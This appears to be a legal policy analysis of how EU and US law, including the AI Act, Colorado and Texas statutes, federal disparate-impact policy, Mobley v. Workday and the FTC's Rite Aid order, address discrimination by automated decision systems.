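This GDPR right already gives people much of what Article 86 of the AI Act promises, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Article 86 should still help people when an official considers software's advice but genuinely makes the decision, because the GDPR right mainly covers fully automated decisions.

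Neither ruling helps claimants much in showing discrimination. A claimant might learn from an explanation that her postal code raised her score, but not how often the software wrongly flags other people in her group. An association could collect and compare hundreds of explanations, but this would take a lot of work and require willing claimants.

### Who supplied the evidence

The four cases rested on very different evidence.

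| Case | Main evidence | Who supplied it | Finding on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Legislation and official descriptions of the system | Campaign groups, a UN expert and the state | A risk, which the court could not assess |
| Childcare benefits | Internal files and data on nationality | The data-protection authority, after pressure from parents, journalists and politicians | The use of nationality was discriminatory |
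| SCHUFA | The weight that banks gave to a low score | A rejected borrower and the referring court | Not at issue |
| Dun & Bradstreet | The company's inadequate explanation | A rejected customer | Not at issue |

The only case that produced a finding of discrimination was the one in which a regulator could demand internal files. This is fairly strong support for the access powers in Articles 74 and 77 of the AI Act. It is weaker support for record-keeping alone, because the Dutch tax authority's files had contained the evidence for years before anyone outside looked at them.

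Nationality was also unusually easy to identify because the model used it directly. If the benefits score relied only on postal codes, an authority would have to measure its effect on each group, and might lack the data on ethnic origin to do so.

### How the burden of proof helps claimants

Long before machine learning, the EU Court of Justice began shifting the burden of proof to the organisation in discrimination cases about opaque decisions.

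In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid workers in the same grade different amounts under a system they could not understand. A union showed that, in a sample of 157 workers, men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The Court held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer must prove that the system is not discriminatory. Similar reasoning could apply to software whose owner will not explain how it works.

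In *Meister* (2012), a company rejected Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, without an interview and would not tell her whom it had hired. The EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a complete refusal to disclose it could be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Such a refusal can therefore strengthen a case that has other evidence, although it may not be enough to start one.

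Statistics are the hardest evidence for outsiders to get. Global Witness could produce its own by buying job ads, but claimants can't do the same with a benefits score. In the childcare case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used official data to compare families. It reported in September 2022 that the scandal had disproportionately affected parents of foreign origin, and that this was enough to presume discrimination, which the tax authority would have to rebut in individual cases. Such a study is probably the most useful thing an equality body can do for claimants who have no data of their own.

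The rule also has gaps. The EU's equality directives cover discrimination based on ethnic origin in many areas of life, but discrimination based on age, disability or religion mainly at work. A disabled person treated unfairly by a benefits score may therefore have to rely on national law for the same help with proof.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation when somebody's fault caused an AI system to harm them. Under the directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output.

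In the invented city, a claimant whose payments had wrongly stopped could have asked a court to order the vendor to hand over its bias tests. This would have given claimants access to some of the documentation that the AI Act reserves for authorities. The claimant would still have had to prove the damage and show that national law allowed compensation for it.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not replace it. The directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026 and includes rules on disclosing evidence, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone does not make a manufacturer liable.

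Opponents of further legislation argue that existing law is enough. The Dutch authorities stopped SyRI and fined the tax authority without any law on AI, and the EU Court of Justice gave people a right to explanations under the GDPR. Data-protection authorities in every member state already have years of experience and can impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Equality law applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. They say another set of rules could mostly produce more paperwork and disputes about which regulator is in charge.

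This argument is persuasive about the legal rules but less persuasive about evidence. Laws against discrimination already applied during the childcare scandal, yet the families waited years because nobody outside the tax authority could see how it chose whom to check. The records required by the AI Act could shorten such waits if equality bodies ask for them, but claimants would still lack the access to evidence that the liability directive would have given them.

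Uuk reported in October 2026 that several members of the European Parliament had proposed reopening the question by adding liability provisions to the AI Act itself, and that the German member Axel Voss had accused the Commission of neglecting the subject. It is unclear whether these proposals would cover discrimination.

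## How US law gives a voluntary framework force

No US agency can fine a company for ignoring NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework can still cost or save a company money if a legislature names it in a statute, a customer writes it into a contract, a bank examiner asks about it, or a judge consults it to decide how careful the company should have been. But these uses give a company a reason to test for discrimination only if discrimination could cost it money, and since April 2025 the federal government has been removing one of the main ways it could.

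### Contracts and reasonable care

An American version of the invented city could write the framework into its contract with the vendor. A clause that only required the vendor to "follow the NIST AI RMF" would be hard to enforce, since the vendor can choose how much of the framework to adopt. A better clause would require the vendor to provide error rates for each ethnic group before delivery and let the city cancel the contract if it didn't. The claimants are not parties to the contract, so they normally could not enforce either clause.

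Courts could use the framework in negligence cases, where they ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. Government guidance and industry practice are evidence of reasonable care, but neither settles the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats had no working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them. A vendor that follows the framework as closely as its competitors do could likewise still be found negligent.

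In most discrimination cases, however, liability doesn't depend on whether the defendant took care. Under *Griggs*, care in choosing a hiring test does not replace proof that the test is job-related, though records of careful testing may help prove it. Such records can also limit damages. In *Kolstad* (1999), the Supreme Court held that good-faith efforts to obey the Civil Rights Act can protect an employer from punitive damages when its managers discriminate intentionally. It is unclear whether any court has used the AI RMF to decide a discrimination case.

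### Colorado's original duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI act, since repealed and replaced, would have given the framework legal weight. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in treatment or outcomes. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems.

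The act made the AI RMF one of the standards for judging whether a deployer's risk-management programme was reasonable. A company sued by the attorney general could also avoid liability by proving that it had found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the latest version of the framework or an equivalent one.

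Suppose the vendor of the benefits score had discovered that its software flagged innocent people in group A more often than innocent people in group B. Its test results alone would not have been enough for the defence, because the vendor also had to correct the violation. The vendor and the attorney general might then have disagreed about what "corrected" means, since equalising the false positive rates would have made some other measure unequal.

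Nobody used this defence. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it. Lawmakers could not agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed the start from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit delays it. Neither act is in effect as of December 2026.

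### What Colorado will require instead

The new act covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential government services. It removes the 2024 act's exemptions for banks and health care (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), so it is broader in that respect.

Colorado's rewritten AI law imposes lighter duties. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), deployers must give people advance notice that a tool covered by the law is in use, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and keep compliance records for at least three years. In some circumstances they must also offer correction of wrong data and a human review. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*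 reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, notes that it also drops the defence for following the AI RMF.

If a Colorado city used the benefits score, a claimant would learn why the city had stopped her payments and could ask a person to reconsider. But the act would not require anyone to compare groups A and B. The city might also argue that the act doesn't cover the score, because the act excludes some fraud-prevention tools that do not materially influence a covered decision. As under the EU AI Act, much depends on whether picking a claim for investigation counts as influencing its outcome.

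According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026), the act makes the developer and the deployer each pay for their share of the fault in a suit under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. This is probably the most useful part of the act for addressing discrimination, because a developer cannot assume that the deployer will bear the whole cost.

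Private parties cannot sue under the act itself; only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was intentional or repeated. The attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise gives companies no firm basis for planning, and wants at least a year to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules. It is unclear whether the attorney general has issued the final rules.

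### Texas and the need to prove intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

US courts often read intent narrowly. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly benefited men. It held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts interpret the act the same way, a vendor that knew its software wrongly flagged group A more often, and sold it unchanged because retraining was expensive, would probably not have violated the act.

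Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. During an investigation, the attorney general can demand descriptions of the training data, the performance metrics and the system's known limitations. It is unclear whether the office has brought a discrimination case under the law.

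The act protects a company that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or a state agency's guidelines. It also protects a company that discovers one through internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk-management framework. The original AI RMF would presumably qualify too, which matters for a benefits-scoring system that generates no text.

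This defence is an odd match for a ban on intentional discrimination, because a company that means to discriminate has little to discover. It makes most sense for a large firm whose managers discover that one of their teams has discriminated on purpose.

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | Texas act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Repealed before it took effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
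| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice, explanation, records and human review | No intentional discrimination |
| Duty to assess a system's impact | Yes | No | No |
| Role of NIST's work | Yardstick for the risk programme, and part of a defence | None | Part of a defence |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Whether such defences reward more than paperwork

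A company that tests for discrimination creates evidence that its opponents can use, which gives it a good reason not to test. A legal defence can offset this. Ohio created one in 2018 for companies that are sued over a data breach and can show that they reasonably followed NIST's cybersecurity framework or a similar standard. Supporters of such a defence can also argue that a small firm needs to know how much care is enough, and that a vague duty of care leaves this unclear until somebody sues.

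The main difficulty is that the AI RMF sets no minimum standard for fair results, so a company can document everything the framework recommends and still leave a large disparity in place. Courts have been too trusting of formal compliance measures before. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues found in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) that federal judges in employment cases increasingly treated anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as signs of fairness, without examining whether they worked.

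A defence based on the "latest version" of the framework also lets NIST change a state's law. That seemed harmless in 2024, but the White House has since instructed NIST to revise the framework.

How much a defence rewards real mitigation depends mostly on its wording. Colorado's was reasonably well designed because the company had to prove that it had both found and corrected the problem. The Texas defence does not expressly require correction, though the separate 60-day period encourages it. California has a better model than either. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including the quality, recency and results of the tests and the employer's response to them. An employer that found a serious gap and did nothing about it would therefore gain little from having tested.

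### The federal retreat from disparate impact

All of this matters less if nobody can hold a company responsible for unequal outcomes. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever they could. The EEOC told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact investigations by the end of September. The Justice Department and other agencies then changed their rules.

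Financial regulators moved in the same direction. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact (ABA Banking Journal's *OCC removes disparate impact from bank examinations* (2025)). Previously, a bank that could not persuade examiners to drop such a finding faced a lower compliance rating, expensive remedies and possible referral to the Justice Department, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*. Banks complained that the statistics behind these findings were often flawed, according to the same article.

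By June 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had rolled back its fair-lending rule (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August seven agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged lenders to set up special credit programmes for underserved communities (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). A lender that finds a racial gap in its approvals now has less federal pressure or encouragement to close it.

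An executive order cannot repeal the employment statute, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Disparate-impact claims about credit are less secure, because the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. Borrowers may therefore lose more than workers from the change in federal policy.

### What bank examiners look for now

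Bank supervisors can give guidance considerable force without making it law, because a bank that displeases its examiners will have to deal with them again. The regulators' old guidance on model risk was officially voluntary, but Congress's auditors concluded that it was a rule, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In April 2026 the OCC (2026) and the two other federal banking agencies replaced it with guidance that banks can depart from without supervisory criticism.

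On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examining how banks use "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC says the framework is most applicable to generative models and to agents that act on their own, and it leaves more conventional models to the April guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no expectations for banks, and they need not use it to assess themselves.

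Much of the OCC framework, including its inventories of systems, named executives and monitoring of systems in use, would be familiar to a reader of the AI RMF. However, the titles of its sixteen components do not mention NIST or discriminatory lending, and neither does the account of its compliance and data components in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The compliance component includes a reminder to examiners that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged and can make outcomes harder to explain. The data component mentions representativeness. An examiner could use either component to ask about race, but would have to think of the question unprompted. It is unclear whether the framework's detailed text refers to fair lending.

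Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework leaves banks to judge for themselves how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. US law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the audits would be the bigger change.

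### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump signed another executive order, which opposed state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The AI company xAI then sued Colorado, arguing that the 2024 act was unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the suit, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

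The suit continued after Colorado replaced the original act. According to LawFuel, a court order suspends enforcement of both acts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final rules to make that request. Unless the court has changed this timetable, the attorney general probably cannot enforce the new act on the day it takes effect.

An executive order cannot override a state law either. Only Congress or a court can, and neither had done so by June 2026, according to GLACIS. In *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected Colorado's act and California's privacy rules on automated decisions to take effect on 1 January.

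Congress might also weaken the federal laws themselves. A draft provision in a bill on digital assets would let financial firms get exemptions from existing laws while they test AI. Civil-rights groups objected in September that this would allow experiments on borrowers "without the expectation of enforcement" (Common Cause et al. (2026)). The provision's status is unclear.

### Mobley v. Workday

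Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact without the government's help. The main case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed in February 2023. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could act as a proxy for race. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools evaluate qualifications.

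Workday had not been Mobley's prospective employer, but the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, which would make it liable under the federal laws against race, sex, age, and disability discrimination (Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*). The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the federal case rests on disparate impact. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

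In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday argued that its tools worked differently for each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge nevertheless saw a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score and screen applicants, and a common injury, the loss of the chance to compete on equal terms.

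Workday then argued that the federal age law gives job applicants, unlike employees, no right to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had already taken that view (HR Dive). Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). A higher court could still reverse her, which would end the age claim even if the software proved to be biased. Claims under California's civil-rights law are also going ahead, at least in part, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from that state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

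#### The secret bias tests

Mobley's lawyers have had great difficulty getting data. They asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's bias-evaluation data, but Workday said that no such data existed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025).

In May 2026 the court also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it in order to give legal advice and Workday had not submitted it to a regulator. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but this did not oblige it to disclose the data.

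Workday also did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to demand the data from them. That ruling depended heavily on Workday's contracts with its customers, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The court ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire, including the reports on race and sex that the EEOC has voted to end.

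A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people who say it discriminated. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of their tests for this reason. One argument for the privilege is that companies might stop testing if they expected to hand every result to their opponents. But the protection harms the public a great deal, and it covers companies whether or not they fix what they find. Despite its weaknesses, New York City's hiring law at least requires employers to publish a summary of the results.

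#### The fight over group claims

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- two companies built the three tools in dispute, using different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on;
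- for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the tools ever scored them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday contain no ages;
- applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed tool and nearly 500 that did not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. Most applicants to any employer get a rejection or no answer, so these reports can't show whether a tool rejected one group more often than another. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have little data for comparing selection rates by age, as they need to do.

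Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. If she refuses to let the applicants sue as a group, few of them could afford the experts and lawyers they would need to continue alone. A group case would still depend on the plaintiffs' lawyers, and in January the judge said that evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

### Regulators that order companies to test

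In a 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) showed how a regulator can turn advice about testing into an obligation. Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the software produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False alerts were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement.

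The FTC's order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. For other automated biometric security systems, and for facial recognition after the ban, Rite Aid had to test accuracy before use and at least once a year afterwards. It also had to examine whether errors varied with traits such as race, sex and age, and shut a system down if it could not control the risks. NIST recommends much the same steps, but the order made them compulsory for Rite Aid for 20 years.

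In the Rite Aid case, the FTC relied on its power over unfair business practices, so it did not need an anti-discrimination statute. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Because Rite Aid settled, no court tested the argument. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order now covers little. The current FTC may not bring a similar case. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against an AI writing service, after the White House called for a review of orders that burden AI.

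States are more likely to take such cases now. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that she accused of failing to test its AI models for disparate impact. One model input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and report to her office. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they don't intend it. An employer's use of the same software can therefore be lawful under Texas's AI law but unlawful under Illinois's. Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).
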